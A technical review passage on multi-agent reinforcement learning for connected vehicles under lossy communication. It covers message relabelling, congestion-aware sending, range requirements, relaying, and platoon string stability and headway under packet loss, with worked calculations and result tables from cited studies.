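Ahilan and Dayan (2020), in *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication*, replace each stored message with the one the sender would send now. The training program computes the new message by running the sender's current policy on its old observation. Messages that report position or speed don't need this, because their meaning never changes.

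One test of the method used a game in which a stationary speaker knows which of five landmarks is the target and has to guide a listener to it. In one version, the channel dropped 25 percent of the messages and replaced them with zeros. The agents learned better with rewritten messages than without rewriting when the program also dropped 25 percent of the rewritten messages at random. Most of this benefit disappeared when the program delivered all of them. The simulated message loss therefore has to apply to old experience as well as new.

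Losing a quarter of the messages did little harm in this game. The speaker sends a message at each of the 25 steps, and every message contains the same information because the target doesn't change. The chance that the first three all fail is only 1.6 percent. Ahilan and Dayan also suggest that the listener, which can observe its own velocity, learns to keep going in the same direction when no message arrives. Lost messages are much harder to handle when a car changes from Stop to Go, because a receiver that carries on as before may be acting on the old decision.

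The agents trained with 25 percent loss were also substantially more robust across a range of loss rates than those trained without loss. Both groups used relabelled messages, so this comparison is better evidence for training with loss than for relabelling.

### Why sending less doesn't protect against loss

Many methods aim to save bandwidth. SchedNet lets only some of the agents transmit at each step. Gating lets each agent learn when to stay silent, and event-triggered sending limits it to transmitting when its information has changed enough. Frequent status messages are robust to loss because they repeat information, and these methods remove that repetition.

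Suppose a channel loses 10 percent of messages independently. If a car repeats its current intention in every message, a receiver has a 0.1 percent chance of still being unaware of a change after three messages. If the car sends the change only once, the chance is 10 percent, and a receiver that misses the message remains unaware until the next transmission.

Sending the change three times in quick succession would fix this if losses were independent, but it helps much less when losses come in bursts. With the same 10 percent average loss and a bad state that persists with probability 0.9, all three copies fail with probability 0.1 × 0.9², or about 8 percent. Spacing the copies further apart would help more, but the warning would arrive later.

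TMC has this weakness too. After each transmission, the sender saves the message and compares later ones with it, whether or not the original arrived. If an important message is lost, the sender stays silent as long as its later messages resemble the lost one, until the timeout forces a new transmission after seven steps. At ten steps per second, that is 0.7 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 14 m.

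The collapse of SchedNet and VBC in the StarCraft tests fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Both methods replaced lost messages with zeros, and a team that sent every message also did very badly when message loss was heavier than in training. The way of replacing lost messages may have mattered more than the number of messages sent.

Forwarding creates a different risk, because each extra transmission is another chance to lose the message. In *Scalable Communication for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Transformer-Based Email Mechanism*, Guo, Shi and Fan (2023) had each agent send its message to one selected neighbor, which could add information and pass it on. This avoids broadcasting, but if each transmission has a 90 percent chance of success, a message that needs three gets through only 73 percent of the time. The experiments compared rewards and tested different group sizes,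 but did not include lost messages.

"Lossy communication" can also mean lossy compression, as it does in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026). This compression shrinks each message, and the receiver restores an approximate version. The receiver still gets a slightly distorted message every time, so tolerance to this compression is little evidence of tolerance to lost messages.

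### When the agents cause the loss

Message dropout uses a fixed loss rate, but on a shared channel the loss rate depends on how often the agents transmit. Sending less can reduce loss by relieving congestion. A policy that learned to send more often when trained at 20 percent loss could push the real loss rate well above 20 percent.

*AFRA* (2026), a method for robots that share a radio channel, uses a simple model in which a transmission succeeds only if no other robot sends in the same time slot. If 50 robots each transmit in a random 2 percent of slots, about 37 percent of slots carry a successful message. If each transmits in 10 percent of slots, only 3 percent do. *AFRA* makes robots wait until their information has reached a certain age before they compete for the channel. After a collision, a robot sends a fresh report instead of repeating the old one.

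In *Learning To Communicate Over An Unknown Shared Network*, Agarwal, Asija and colleagues (2025) trained a policy called QNet to decide when to communicate. Each agent tracks one vehicle by requesting its position and speed from a nearby server, and decides every tenth of a second whether to send a request. The agent's reward is higher when its estimate of the vehicle's state is more accurate, so it needs recent data. Requesting too rarely means few updates arrive, but requesting too often leaves them stuck in a queue.

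The training simulator models the network as a single queue, in which the packet at the front gets through in each time slot with probability q. A low q represents a congested network. Agarwal and colleagues trained three versions of the policy, each for a different range of q between 0.05 and 1, because a single version hardly adapted its request rate. In use, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated reward across all three versions.

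QNet then ran without further training on a real Wi-Fi network with 5 to 50 agents. The tracked vehicles came from a traffic simulator. The table compares QNet's average tracking error with that of agents that always send a request.

| Agents | Always request | QNet |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 31.3 | 25.0 |

With five agents, the network had spare capacity, so sending fewer requests only made the data older. With 25 agents, QNet had the same error as the policy of always requesting data, but agents that always requested data sent about one and a half times as many requests. QNet was clearly better with 30 and 40 agents.

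Both policies did badly with 50 agents. A rough calculation suggests this was because the network stayed close to its limit even if the agents requested very little. Besides making requests, each agent sent a 1,024-byte sensor message ten times a second, so 50 agents produced 4.1 megabits of these messages per second on a network with a nominal rate of 6 megabits per second. Answering every request would add another 4.1 megabits per second, and QNet could reduce only these replies.

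Agarwal and colleagues also tested which information the policy needs. Its reward declined during training when the age of the latest update was not an input. Adding the number of unanswered requests and the time between replies brought no improvement, apparently because age was a good enough sign of how congested the network was.

Cars that broadcast directly to each other could not use this method unchanged. A QNet agent learns about congestion from the replies to its requests, but a broadcasting car gets no replies and doesn't know how old its information is at the receivers. It could instead use the age of the messages it receives from other cars. That would reveal general congestion, which affects every car nearby, but not a truck that blocks only the car's own signal.

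## Coordination with a limited communication range

Repeating a message helps against random loss but not when the receiver is out of range, because every copy fails until the two cars move closer or the obstacle between them is gone. Limited range therefore acts like a very long burst of loss between the same pair of cars.

How long two cars stay out of contact depends on their relative speed. If two cars are heading the same way, 50 m too far apart to receive each other's messages, and the rear car is 1 m/s faster, they stay out of contact for 50 seconds. Two oncoming cars at 30 m/s each close at 60 m/s, so with a range of 150 m they can exchange messages for only 5 seconds as they pass. With 20 oncoming cars per kilometer, a new one comes into range about every 0.8 seconds.

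### The range each maneuver needs

A car that learns by radio about a stationary hazard needs a range of at least

R = v·(t_r + t_m) + v²/(2b),

where v is its speed, t_r its reaction time, t_m the wait for the first message once the car is in range, and b its braking rate. At 30 m/s and 3 m/s², braking alone takes 150 m, and a one-second reaction raises this to 180 m. If half the messages get through, independently and at ten per second, it takes ten messages to be 99.9 percent sure of receiving one. That adds another second, for a total of 210 m.

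| Maneuver | Assumptions | Distance between the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car that brakes | 30 m/s, equal braking, one-second reaction | 30 m |
| Crossing without traffic lights | Both cars 55 m from their stop lines | 78 m, or 92 m if the paths cross 10 m beyond the lines |
| Stopping for a stationary car | 30 m/s, 3 m/s², one-second reaction | 180 m |
| Overtaking with oncoming traffic | Both cars at 25 m/s, 8 seconds in the opposite lane | 400 m |

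Following another car needs the least range because the car ahead also takes some distance to stop. In the European field trial, 90 percent awareness on highways extended to between 100 and 400 m, depending on the site. Three of the four sites would cover the 180 m stop, but only two would cover 210 m. Awareness requires only one message per second, whereas Boban and d'Orey note that platooning might need one every 100 milliseconds or less.

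Overtaking requires a communication range at or beyond the limit. *Connected and Automated Vehicles Investment and Smart Infrastructure in Tennessee Part 3* reports a slightly longer range in its Chattanooga tests, but only for links to roadside equipment, and few messages arrive at that maximum range.

Cars at the crossing need a shorter range, but a building often stands between them. A car at 50 km/h needs 46 m to react and stop at 3 m/s². If it starts listening 55 m before the line, it has 9 m to spare, or about 0.65 seconds, enough for six messages. With the blocked-path and fading formulas given earlier, about 23 percent of messages would fail at 78 m and 38 percent at 92 m. At a 38 percent failure rate, all six messages fail 0.3 percent of the time if losses are independent, but 22 percent if a failure carries over to the next message with probability 0.9.

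Road measurements suggest that a 55 m range is often feasible. *Increasing Traffic Flows with DSRC Technology* (2018) reports a test at a Pittsburgh intersection with houses and trees between a car and a roadside unit. The car sent more than 300 messages from each of several points, 25 m apart. The average gap between received messages fell steeply as the car approached from 150 m to 125 m, and leveled off at about 100 m. Reception may be worse between the antennas of two cars on crossing streets.

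Communication range also depends on local surroundings. *Radio channel measurements at street intersections for vehicle-to-vehicle safety applications* (2010) found that a blocked view harmed coverage most where few other objects could reflect the signal. Reflections from roadside buildings sometimes supplied a considerable part of the received power, so a lone building on one corner may be worse than buildings on all four. *Empirical Study of DSRC Performance Based on Safety Pilot Model Deployment Data* (2016), which analyzed links between roadside units and 1,050 vehicles in everyday use, found that obstruction was among the strongest influences on range and that weather had little effect.

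### Inputs for a changing set of neighbors

A basic neural network has a fixed number of inputs, but the number of cars in range keeps changing. The simplest solution is to give the network fixed slots, such as "nearest car ahead" and "nearest car behind". If the nearest car's messages don't arrive, the next car's data fills its slot, and the policy acts on a gap that looks longer than it is. The receiving car's own radar can catch this error, but only for vehicles in view.

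Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Facilitating Connected Autonomous Vehicle Operations Using Space-weighted Information Fusion*, object that fixed slots and fixed grids can't adapt when the communication range changes. One alternative, Deep Sets, passes each car's data through the same small network and adds up the results, so the order and number of cars don't matter. But the sum from 80 cars is much larger than the sum from 40, and distant cars count as much as near ones. Dong and colleagues instead use a weighted average,

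F = Σ w_i·φ(x_i), with w_i = (1/d_i) / Σ(1/d_j),

where x_i is the data from car i, φ the small network and d_i the distance to car i. For cars at 50, 100 and 200 m, the weights are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. If the nearest car's message is missing, the other two weights become 0.67 and 0.33, so the gap doesn't enter the average as a zero. The drawback is that an average hides how many cars contributed to it.

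They tested this with a single learning car that changed lanes among human-driven vehicles on a 500 m loop. With 40 vehicles, the average reward over ten test runs was 1,040, compared with 915 for the plain sum. With 20 vehicles, the average rewards were 1,560 and 1,511, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Attention networks learn how much weight to give each message by comparing it with the receiving car's own situation. Messages that seem more relevant get more weight, which can depend on speed, lane or message age as well as distance. The weights usually add up to 1, so if only one message is available, it gets the full weight however old it is. Including the car's own observation among the weighted inputs avoids this.

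Graph networks treat cars as points and working links as lines between them. In each round, every car combines its neighbors' vectors with its own, so after three rounds a car's vector can contain information from three links away. A simulator can run all three rounds within one time step, but on the road each round needs a new transmission, because a car can't pass on what it hasn't received yet.

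### Relaying and its delay

Cars can also use the same forwarding deliberately to extend their range. A car in the middle of a junction has a clear line of sight down both roads, so it can relay messages between two cars separated by a corner building. If each transmission waits about 50 milliseconds for its slot, the relay adds 50 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 0.7 m. This is a small delay for replacing a blocked path with two clear ones, but the relay depends on a car being in the right place, whereas a roadside unit would always be at the junction.

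On a highway, three transmissions of 60 m each cover the 180 m needed for a stop. More generally, if each car repeats the record until it gets through, the average delay over h transmissions is

h·(D + T·(1 − s)/s),

where D is the delay of one transmission, T the interval between repeats and s the chance that a transmission succeeds. With D = 50 and T = 100 milliseconds, three transmissions take 150 milliseconds on perfect links and 450 milliseconds when half the attempts fail. At 30 m/s, a car travels 4.5 m and 13.5 m in those times.

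Relaying also uses channel capacity, because every forwarded record lengthens a message or requires a new one. Boban and d'Orey cite an earlier comparison that found only limited benefit from relaying ordinary status messages. Those messages often arrive directly, so the result may not apply to a junction where direct signals are blocked.

### Sharing experience within a radius

Communication range can also limit how vehicles learn. *Multi-Agent Probabilistic Ensembles with Trajectory Sampling for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Wen, Huang et al., 2024) introduced MA-PETS, and *Multi-agent Uncertainty-Aware Pessimistic Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Wen, Li et al., 2025) followed it with MA-PMBRL. In both systems, each car learns a model that predicts how traffic will respond to its actions, and uses the model to decide how to drive. This takes less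 driving than pure trial and error, but the model's quality depends on the recordings it learns from, so cars benefit from sharing theirs.

In the main tests, eight CAVs and a varying number of human-driven vehicles drive around a 480 m figure-eight track with no traffic lights at its junction. At the end of each training run, every CAV sends its latest recordings to all CAVs within d meters.

MA-PETS trains five neural networks on these recordings. Every tenth of a second, it uses them to simulate 400 possible action sequences, each 2.5 seconds long. It generates new sequences similar to the best 10%, repeats this up to five times, and then carries out only the first action of the best sequence. MA-PMBRL trains a policy instead. It evaluates the policy using the least favorable model that still fits the recordings, so gaps in the data are less likely to make a risky action look good.

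Wen and colleagues varied the communication range d from 0 to 200 m. They scored MA-PETS on agility, the average distance covered per time step before any collision, and on safety, the share of the run completed before one. Both scores improved with range up to a certain distance and improved little beyond it. MA-PMBRL showed the same pattern. The communication load kept rising with range, as the table shows.

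| Range d | Load, MA-PETS | Load, MA-PMBRL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 | 0 |
| 50 m | 330 | 242 |
| 100 m | 1,866 | 1,444 |
| 150 m | 6,140 | 5,635 |
| 200 m | 10,961 | 7,193 |

The MA-PMBRL load rose about sixfold from 50 to 100 m but only 28 percent from 150 to 200 m. Both papers call the growth in load exponential, but exponential growth would multiply the load by the same factor for every 50 m added. The load must eventually level off because eight cars have only 56 links. It has no stated unit, but the highest MA-PETS figure is close to 11,200, the number of recorded steps exchanged if every car sends all 200 steps of a run to the other seven.

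This way of counting exaggerates the radio traffic if the cars broadcast. One broadcast reaches every receiver, so eight cars would transmit 1,600 recorded steps per run at any range. The drawback of a longer range would then be interference, since stronger signals also reach distant cars that don't need them.

### What the clique-cover bound means

Both papers also offer a mathematical explanation for why the gains level off. It concerns regret, the reward that the cars miss out on compared with the best policy, added up over all cars and time steps. A clique is a group of cars that are all within range of one another. Let χ be the smallest number of cliques that covers all the cars, I the number of cars and T the number of time steps. The part of the MA-PETS regret bound that depends on range grows roughly as

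√(χ·I·T).

Cars in the same clique share their recordings, so each can learn from the driving of the whole group. Without communication, each of the eight cars is its own clique, and √(χ·I) is 8. With two cliques it falls to 4, and with one to 2.8. More range lowers the bound only if it reduces the number of cliques. In the simulations, that number stopped falling beyond a certain range, which is consistent with performance leveling off.

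The bound describes a worst case and treats each car as driving in its own copy of the traffic, although cars on one track get in each other's way. The MA-PMBRL bound also has a term for each car that neither more data nor more range can reduce. At the discount factor used, 0.98, this term alone exceeds the largest possible shortfall in reward. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee good driving, but it helps explain how range affects learning.

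In both systems, the communication range limits only the sharing of experience. While driving, a car uses its own speed and position, along with its observations of the vehicles directly ahead and behind, up to 75 m away, so switching off the radio after training would not change how it drives. These experiments therefore can't show how far a Stop or Go message has to travel.

Recordings are also much less urgent than driving messages. A car that misses an exchange can get the data after a later run or over a mobile network overnight. When Wen and colleagues made 25 or 50 percent of the exchanges fail at d = 100 m, agility and safety fluctuated, but MA-PETS still learned the task within 15 runs.

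### Range sweeps in driving tasks

There is less evidence on the range needed while driving. *DSRC & C-V2X Comparison for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2022) reports how long CAVs took to pass an intersection at different traffic levels and the maximum distance at which they received messages.

| Traffic level | C-V2X range | Time with C-V2X | DSRC range | Time with DSRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
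| 100 | 500 m | 30.6 s | 500 m | 30.6 s |
| 250 | 200 m | 38.5 s | 250 m | 38.3 s |
| 400 | 130 m | 56.8 s | 250 m | 52.6 s |
| 550 | 90 m | 65.0 s | 250 m | 56.5 s |
| 700 | 70 m | 68.4 s | 250 m | 59.8 s |

With C-V2X, the time more than doubles as the range shrinks from 500 to 70 m, but traffic increases too. The DSRC results show that traffic accounts for most of the change, because the time rises from 38 to 60 seconds between traffic levels 250 and 700 even though the range stays at 250 m.

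Comparing the two radios at the same traffic level gives a better idea of the effect of range. At level 700, the longer range goes with a saving of 8.6 seconds, or 13 percent. At level 250, where the ranges differ by only 50 m, the saving is 0.2 seconds. The radios may also differ in how often messages arrive, so range may not explain the whole saving.

Dong and colleagues also varied the range in their lane-changing task and concluded that the appropriate range depends on traffic density. Their program divides each distance by the communication range before passing it to the network, so a car 100 m away appears as 1.0 at a range of 100 m and 0.5 at 200 m. If someone repeats the test with a fixed policy, changing the range after training will therefore give the policy incorrectly scaled values for every distance received by radio.

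### A fixed radius and a falling curve

All these driving and learning simulations need a rule for what happens at the edge of the communication range, and a fixed radius is quick to compute. To shorten training, *Scheduling Out-of-Coverage Vehicular Communications Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a paper on managing radio slots, assumes perfect decoding within 120 m and none beyond. Taghavi and Vahidi also use a fixed radius.

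Measured reception falls gradually. Combining the fading and path-loss formulas given earlier leads to

PRR(d) = exp(−(d/d₀)^n),

where d₀ is the distance at which 37 percent of messages arrive and n describes how quickly the signal weakens. The path-loss formulas give n = 2.2 for a clear path before the breakpoint and 3.67 for a path blocked by buildings. *Distributed Algorithm for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections* (2017) uses the same form with n = 1, fitted to measurements from General Motors cars on test freeways. As n increases, the curve gets steeper and approaches a fixed radius. The table shows the PRR in percent for d₀ = 100 m.

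| Distance | n = 1 | n = 2.2 | n = 3.67 | Fixed radius of 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 61 | 80 | 92 | 100 |
| 78 m | 46 | 56 | 67 | 100 |
| 150 m | 22 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

A fixed radius overestimates reception inside the circle and underestimates it outside. At 78 m, the distance for the crossing, a car would miss a third to a half of the messages, but with a fixed radius it receives them all. At 150 m with n = 1, a car would receive at least one of ten independent messages 92 percent of the time, but with a fixed radius it receives none.

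With a fixed communication radius, a departing car disappears from a policy's observations once. At the edge of a realistic range, with a PRR of 37 percent, the car's messages switch between arriving and missing almost five times a second. A policy trained on a fixed radius has never encountered these interruptions. Keeping the last valid record for a short time would smooth out much of the switching, and randomly deleting messages during training would expose the policy to similar gaps.

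The finding that extra range eventually brings little benefit probably still holds when reception declines gradually with distance. Very distant cars matter less to most maneuvers, and MA-PETS still learned when half the exchanges failed. However, a threshold in meters from one reception model may not apply to another, because the PRR at 100 m can be 100 percent in one model and 37 percent in another.

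Cliques also become less clear-cut. Four cars need 12 working links to form a clique, and if each link works 90 percent of the time, all 12 work at once in only 28 percent of exchanges. Recordings can still spread over several runs, but a Stop or Go message has to arrive sooner.

The shape of the curve may matter less than what blocks the signal. *Distributed Algorithm for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections* calculated how much communication failures would delay its collision-avoidance method. The delay differed by at most 20 percent between an open freeway and one with tunnels and bridges, but neither setting had a building on the corner of a junction. In *5.9 GHz inter-vehicle communication at intersections*, Mangel, Klemp and Hartenstein provide a path-loss and fading model for junctions with corner buildings, based on real measurements. A simulator could use this model instead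 of a circular communication range.

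## Platoons under packet loss

Radio communication is easier in a platoon because the vehicles drive one behind another, so neighbors stay within a few tens of meters and no building comes between them. But they follow so closely that a late reaction matters, and one vehicle's mistake affects every vehicle behind it. Control engineers have calculated how much extra distance between vehicles a given packet loss rate requires, and their results are a useful standard for judging learned controllers.

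### What the message adds to radar

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead using on-board sensors, usually radar. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds V2V messages. Radar measures the gap and the closing speed. But sensors have difficulty measuring relative acceleration, so vehicles commonly obtain it by radio (Maass, Vargas and colleagues, 2024, *Stochastic L_p string stability analysis in predecessor-following platoons under packet losses*).

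The delay before radar detects braking is short but important. If the vehicle ahead begins to brake at 3 m/s², after a tenth of a second it has slowed by 0.3 m/s and the gap has shrunk by only 1.5 cm, which a radar may not yet distinguish from noise. The vehicle can report the braking at once in a message. If the message contains the commanded acceleration, as in the model by Maass and colleagues, it can arrive before the brakes take full effect.

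### The headway rule and string stability

Most of the work on lossy platoons uses a constant time headway. The desired gap is

d = d₀ + h·v,

where d₀ is the distance at standstill, v the vehicle's speed and h the time headway in seconds. With d₀ = 2 m and h = 0.9 seconds, a vehicle keeps a gap of 24.5 m at 25 m/s and 11 m at 10 m/s.

The headway must be long enough for string stability, which means that a disturbance shrinks as it passes back along the platoon. Suppose the first follower's gap is off by 1 m. If each vehicle passes on an error 5 percent smaller than the one it received, the error falls to 0.36 m after 20 more vehicles. If the error instead grows by 5 percent at each vehicle, it reaches 2.65 m, although no single driver would notice much difference between the two controllers.

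Engines and brakes respond to a command with a lag τ, which limits how short the headway can be. *Mobility and Safety Benefits of Connectivity in CACC Vehicle Strings* (Vegamoor, Yan and colleagues, 2020) gives the minimum for ACC as 2τ. Passenger cars have lags of 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, so they need a headway of 0.4 to 1 second, or 12 to 30 m at 30 m/s. Heavy vehicles can need more than 30 m, and at that distance they lose much of the fuel saving from driving in another vehicle's slipstream.

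String stability doesn't by itself rule out a crash. The usual condition limits the total energy of the error over time, while a collision depends on the error's peak. Vegamoor and colleagues proved that, for identical vehicles, the same condition also keeps the peak below a limit that doesn't grow with the length of the platoon. This limit depends on how hard the leader brakes or accelerates, and may still be larger than the gap between vehicles. Chen and Cetinkaya (2025), in *Time-Discretized Simulation of Vehicle Platoons*, therefore calculate the absolute minimum distance between vehicles for controllers that are already string stable. They warn that packet loss can be critical when it coincides with sudden braking.

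### The headway that a lossy channel requires

The controller analyzed by Vegamoor and colleagues sets each vehicle's commanded acceleration to

u = L·K_a·a_ahead + K_v·(v_ahead − v) + K_p·(actual gap − desired gap).

The gains K_a, K_v and K_p determine how strongly the vehicle reacts to each term. The vehicle receives only the acceleration a_ahead by radio. L is the link variable, so a lost message removes the first term and leaves an ordinary ACC controller for that time step.

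If γ is the share of messages that arrive, replacing L with its average γ leads to a minimum headway of

h_min = 2τ / (1 + γ·K_a).

Setting γ to 1 gives the headway limit for a perfect channel, which Darbha, Konduri and Pagilla derived in *Benefits of V2V Communication for Autonomous and Connected Vehicles* (2018). They add that this limit may not be tight, so shorter headways may be possible. Setting γ to 0 gives the ACC limit of 2τ.

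The table shows the formula's results for τ = 0.5 seconds and K_a = 0.4, the values that Vegamoor and colleagues simulated. The gap and traffic flow are calculated for a speed of 25 m/s, a standstill distance of 2 m and vehicles 5 m long.

| Messages that arrive | Minimum headway | Gap | Vehicles per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0.71 s | 19.9 m | 3,620 |
| 90 percent | 0.74 s | 20.4 m | 3,550 |
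| 70 percent | 0.78 s | 21.5 m | 3,390 |
| 40 percent | 0.86 s | 23.6 m | 3,150 |
| None (ACC) | 1.00 s | 27.0 m | 2,810 |

Losing a tenth of the messages increases this controller's minimum gap by half a meter. Even when most messages fail, communication still allows a shorter gap than radar alone. Packet loss increases the gap more for a controller that relies more on the messages. With K_a = 0.9, the minimum gap rises from 0.53 seconds on a perfect channel to 0.74 seconds at 40 percent reception.

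Vegamoor and colleagues tested the formula on six vehicles with a Gilbert channel, a simple form of the burst model described earlier. The channel delivered every message in its good state and 20 percent in its bad state, which lasted ten messages on average. Overall, 40 percent of messages arrived. The leader braked from 25 to 16 m/s at 9 m/s². The spacing errors grew along the platoon with a headway of 0.75 seconds, which is long enough for a perfect channel, but shrank with a headway of 0.9 seconds.

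Suppose the leader's speed rises and falls every 5.4 seconds. In the averaged equations, with a headway of 0.75 seconds and a perfect channel, each vehicle reduces the speed swing by 1.4 percent. At 40 percent reception, each vehicle enlarges it by 7.7 percent, so the twentieth follower's swing is 4.4 times the leader's. Because the growth per vehicle is small, a test with only three or four vehicles could easily miss the instability. With a headway of 0.9 seconds at the same reception rate, each vehicle reduces the swing by 2.4 percent.

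The formula's weakness is that it describes the mean of many trips, and any single trip can differ from that mean. The proof also multiplies averages from successive time steps, which requires each reception to be independent of earlier ones. Receptions aren't independent in a burst model, so the evidence for bursts comes mainly from the simulation. Gordon, Vargas and Peters (2022), in *Mean square stability conditions for platoons with lossy inter-vehicle communication channels*, use a stricter test that requires the variance of the spacing errors to settle as well as the mean. They caution that an individual trip may still be erratic. Their conditions allow different vehicles and losses that are correlated between links, but also assume that each link's losses are independent over time.

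The simple averaging argument fails when a vehicle receives messages from the two vehicles ahead of it. Vegamoor, Rathinam and Darbha (2020), in *String Stability of Connected Vehicle Platoons under Lossy V2V Communication*, derived a minimum headway for this arrangement under burst loss. They checked it in simulation with a vehicle model they had validated against a real Lincoln MKZ.

### Sending more often

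Instead of a longer headway, the platoon could use more messages. For platoons that keep the last received command, Maass and colleagues proved that string stability holds if the perfect-channel design is string stable and

α·λ > g + 1/h,

where λ is the number of messages sent per second, α the share that arrives, and g a limit on how strongly the perfect-channel platoon reacts to disturbances. The left side is the number of messages that arrive per second. A link that loses half its messages can therefore meet the condition by sending twice as many, provided the channel has room. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a platoon that fails it may still be stable.

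This remedy works only if packets are lost independently, but in the European field trial they were lost in bursts. The result also assumes that all vehicles send at the same time. If they take turns, the sending rate the proof requires grows with the number of vehicles, so the guarantee no longer holds for platoons of arbitrary length.

*Research on the Influence of Communication Delay and Packet Loss* reports that platoons are much more sensitive to delay and packet loss. In its simulations, which use no learning, spacing errors rose from 0.1 to 0.78 m as the delay rose from 0 to 8 milliseconds, and accelerations ranged from −4.8 to 2.2 m/s² at 30 percent loss. It reports that platoons become unstable at 8 milliseconds of delay with 30 percent loss. These results are hard to reconcile with the other work. Ordinary C-V2X delays are several times longer than 8 milliseconds, and a vehicle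 at 30 m/s covers only 0.24 m in 8 milliseconds, so outdated positions alone don't explain the larger error.

### Holding, zeroing and extrapolating

The value a controller should substitute for a lost message depends on the quantity. Zero is a very poor guess for position, as explained earlier, but a reasonable one for acceleration, because the vehicle ahead is often keeping its speed.

If K_a = 0.4 and the vehicle ahead is braking at 3 m/s², the correct contribution to the command is −1.2 m/s². If the last message received already contained this braking value, holding it causes no error, while zeroing it leaves the command 1.2 m/s² too high. If the last message instead contained an acceleration of 2 m/s², holding it contributes +0.8 m/s² and leaves the command 2 m/s² too high, compared with 1.2 m/s² for zeroing. Holding is therefore better while a maneuver continues but worse when the maneuver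 changes during the outage. The controller's other two terms still work from radar and gradually correct either error.

Gordon and colleagues study platoons in which the position itself comes by radio, and there the options differ more. One method extrapolates the position from the last two estimates,

new estimate = 2 × last estimate − the one before,

which assumes constant speed. Another sets the controller's error to zero, which amounts to assuming that the gap is exactly right. A third holds the previous error and the previous command. They show that the choice can decide whether the spacing errors settle at all, even with the same controller and the same loss rate. A comparison between a learned policy and a conventional controller therefore needs to state how the conventional one fills the gaps.

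### Falling back to radar

When messages stop, a platoon can return to ACC, but ACC needs a longer headway. In the table above, the minimum gap rises from 19.9 to 27.0 m. If each vehicle drops back at 1 m/s relative to the one ahead, widening the gaps takes about seven seconds, and the fifth follower ends up 36 m farther behind the leader. Until the gaps have opened, the platoon runs ACC at a headway too short for string stability.

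In *Adapting Time Headway in Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control to Network Reliability*, Alsuhaim, Rayamajhi and colleagues (2021) point out that earlier fallback methods kept the headway fixed, and instead adjust it according to the length of recent loss bursts. A platoon can then widen its gaps as the link gets worse and keep them short while the link works well. The method can react only to bursts that have already happened, so the platoon still needs some reserve for the first one.

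Vegamoor and colleagues also simulated 10,000 emergency stops each for ACC and CACC to estimate how much communication improves safety. Six vehicles with randomly chosen braking limits drove at 30 m/s with a one-second headway, and the leader braked as hard as it could. The CACC platoons had fewer and less severe collisions. But every message arrived in these simulations, so they don't measure how much of this benefit remains under packet loss.

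### Learned platoons without loss in training

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control* (Chu, Chinchali and Katti, 2020) introduced NeurComm, a common starting point for learned platoon control. Each vehicle learns from its own observations and from messages that its neighbors encode with neural networks. A spatial discount factor gives less weight to rewards earned by more distant vehicles, which stabilizes training because a vehicle has little influence on them.

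The paper says that NeurComm reduces "information loss", meaning the information lost when a network merges several messages into one, not lost packets. Its two eight-vehicle platoon tasks include no message loss. FPrint, a simpler method that shows each vehicle its neighbors' current policies, scored better on both. Xu and colleagues later credited NeurComm with partly mitigating communication failure, which those tests could not have shown.

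*Deep Reinforcement Learning Aided Platoon Control Relying on V2X Information* (Lei, Liu et al., 2022) examines which information is worth sending to a learned controller. Extra inputs can make a good policy harder to learn, as in the pursuit game with message dropout, so the method measures a message's value by how much it improves prediction of the vehicle's next state, and gives the most valuable messages priority. The formal model assumes that the extra information is available before every decision. Packet loss would lower a message's value, and could change the ranking if some messages are lost more often than others.

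*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Peake, McCalmon and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest test of channel mismatch in a learned platoon. Five cars drove along a road of 30 grid cells behind a leader that repeatedly braked and accelerated, and each tried to stay three cells behind the car ahead. In one version, every car broadcast its neural network's internal state to all the others; in a second, the cars learned when and what to communicate; and in a third, they sent no messages.

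After training, Peake and colleagues placed a jammer with a range of six cells beside the road. None of the cars had encountered a jammer before. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the gap, in cells.

| Version | Without jammer | With jammer |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast to all | 0.96 | 3.20, three cars collided |
| Learned communication | 0.69 | 1.07, no collisions |
| No messages | 1.36 | Not tested |

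A jammer can't affect cars that use no messages, so 1.36 is a fair estimate for the empty cell. The broadcasting cars did more than twice as badly, at 3.20, so at least four fifths of the increase from 0.96 was due to mismatch.

The cars with learned communication still beat the cars without messages. One likely reason is that many of their messages were close to zero in normal driving, so a missing message looked much like an ordinary one. The evidence is limited because the grid is coarse, the results come from the best of five training runs, and the paper doesn't report how many jammed drives it averaged.

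### How DCT-MARL handles delay and loss

DCT-MARL, the platoon method by Xu and colleagues, does train on an imperfect channel. Part of its design resembles *Multi-Timescale Control and Communications with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which trained a platoon controller with delays from a detailed C-V2X simulation and added the delay and the history of past actions to the controller's input. DCT-MARL's input is

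(position, speed, acceleration, last command, message delay).

The last command helps the policy work out what is happening when messages are late or missing. When a message arrives, the vehicle calculates its delay from a timestamp. The paper doesn't specify whether this delay value keeps growing during an outage, as the age of information would. If the value stays fixed, a two-second-old record would look as fresh as it did on arrival.

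To deal with packet loss, each vehicle chooses which other vehicles to listen to. During training, the critic estimates how much vehicle i's choice of action would change if it took vehicle j's action into account. If the change exceeds a threshold, the pair gets the label "communicate". A small network learns to predict these labels from vehicle i's own observations and the identity of vehicle j, so the critic isn't needed after training. A gating network then selects a limited number of senders.

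A further step weights senders by their place in the platoon. The weights halve with each position and add up to 1. If the last of six vehicles hears all five others, the vehicle directly ahead gets a weight of 0.52 and the next one 0.26. If the nearest message is missing, the largest weight, now 0.53, goes to the vehicle two places ahead, whose message may not yet show that the vehicle in between is braking. In the tests, vehicles relied mostly on messages from ahead but also made considerable use of those from behind.

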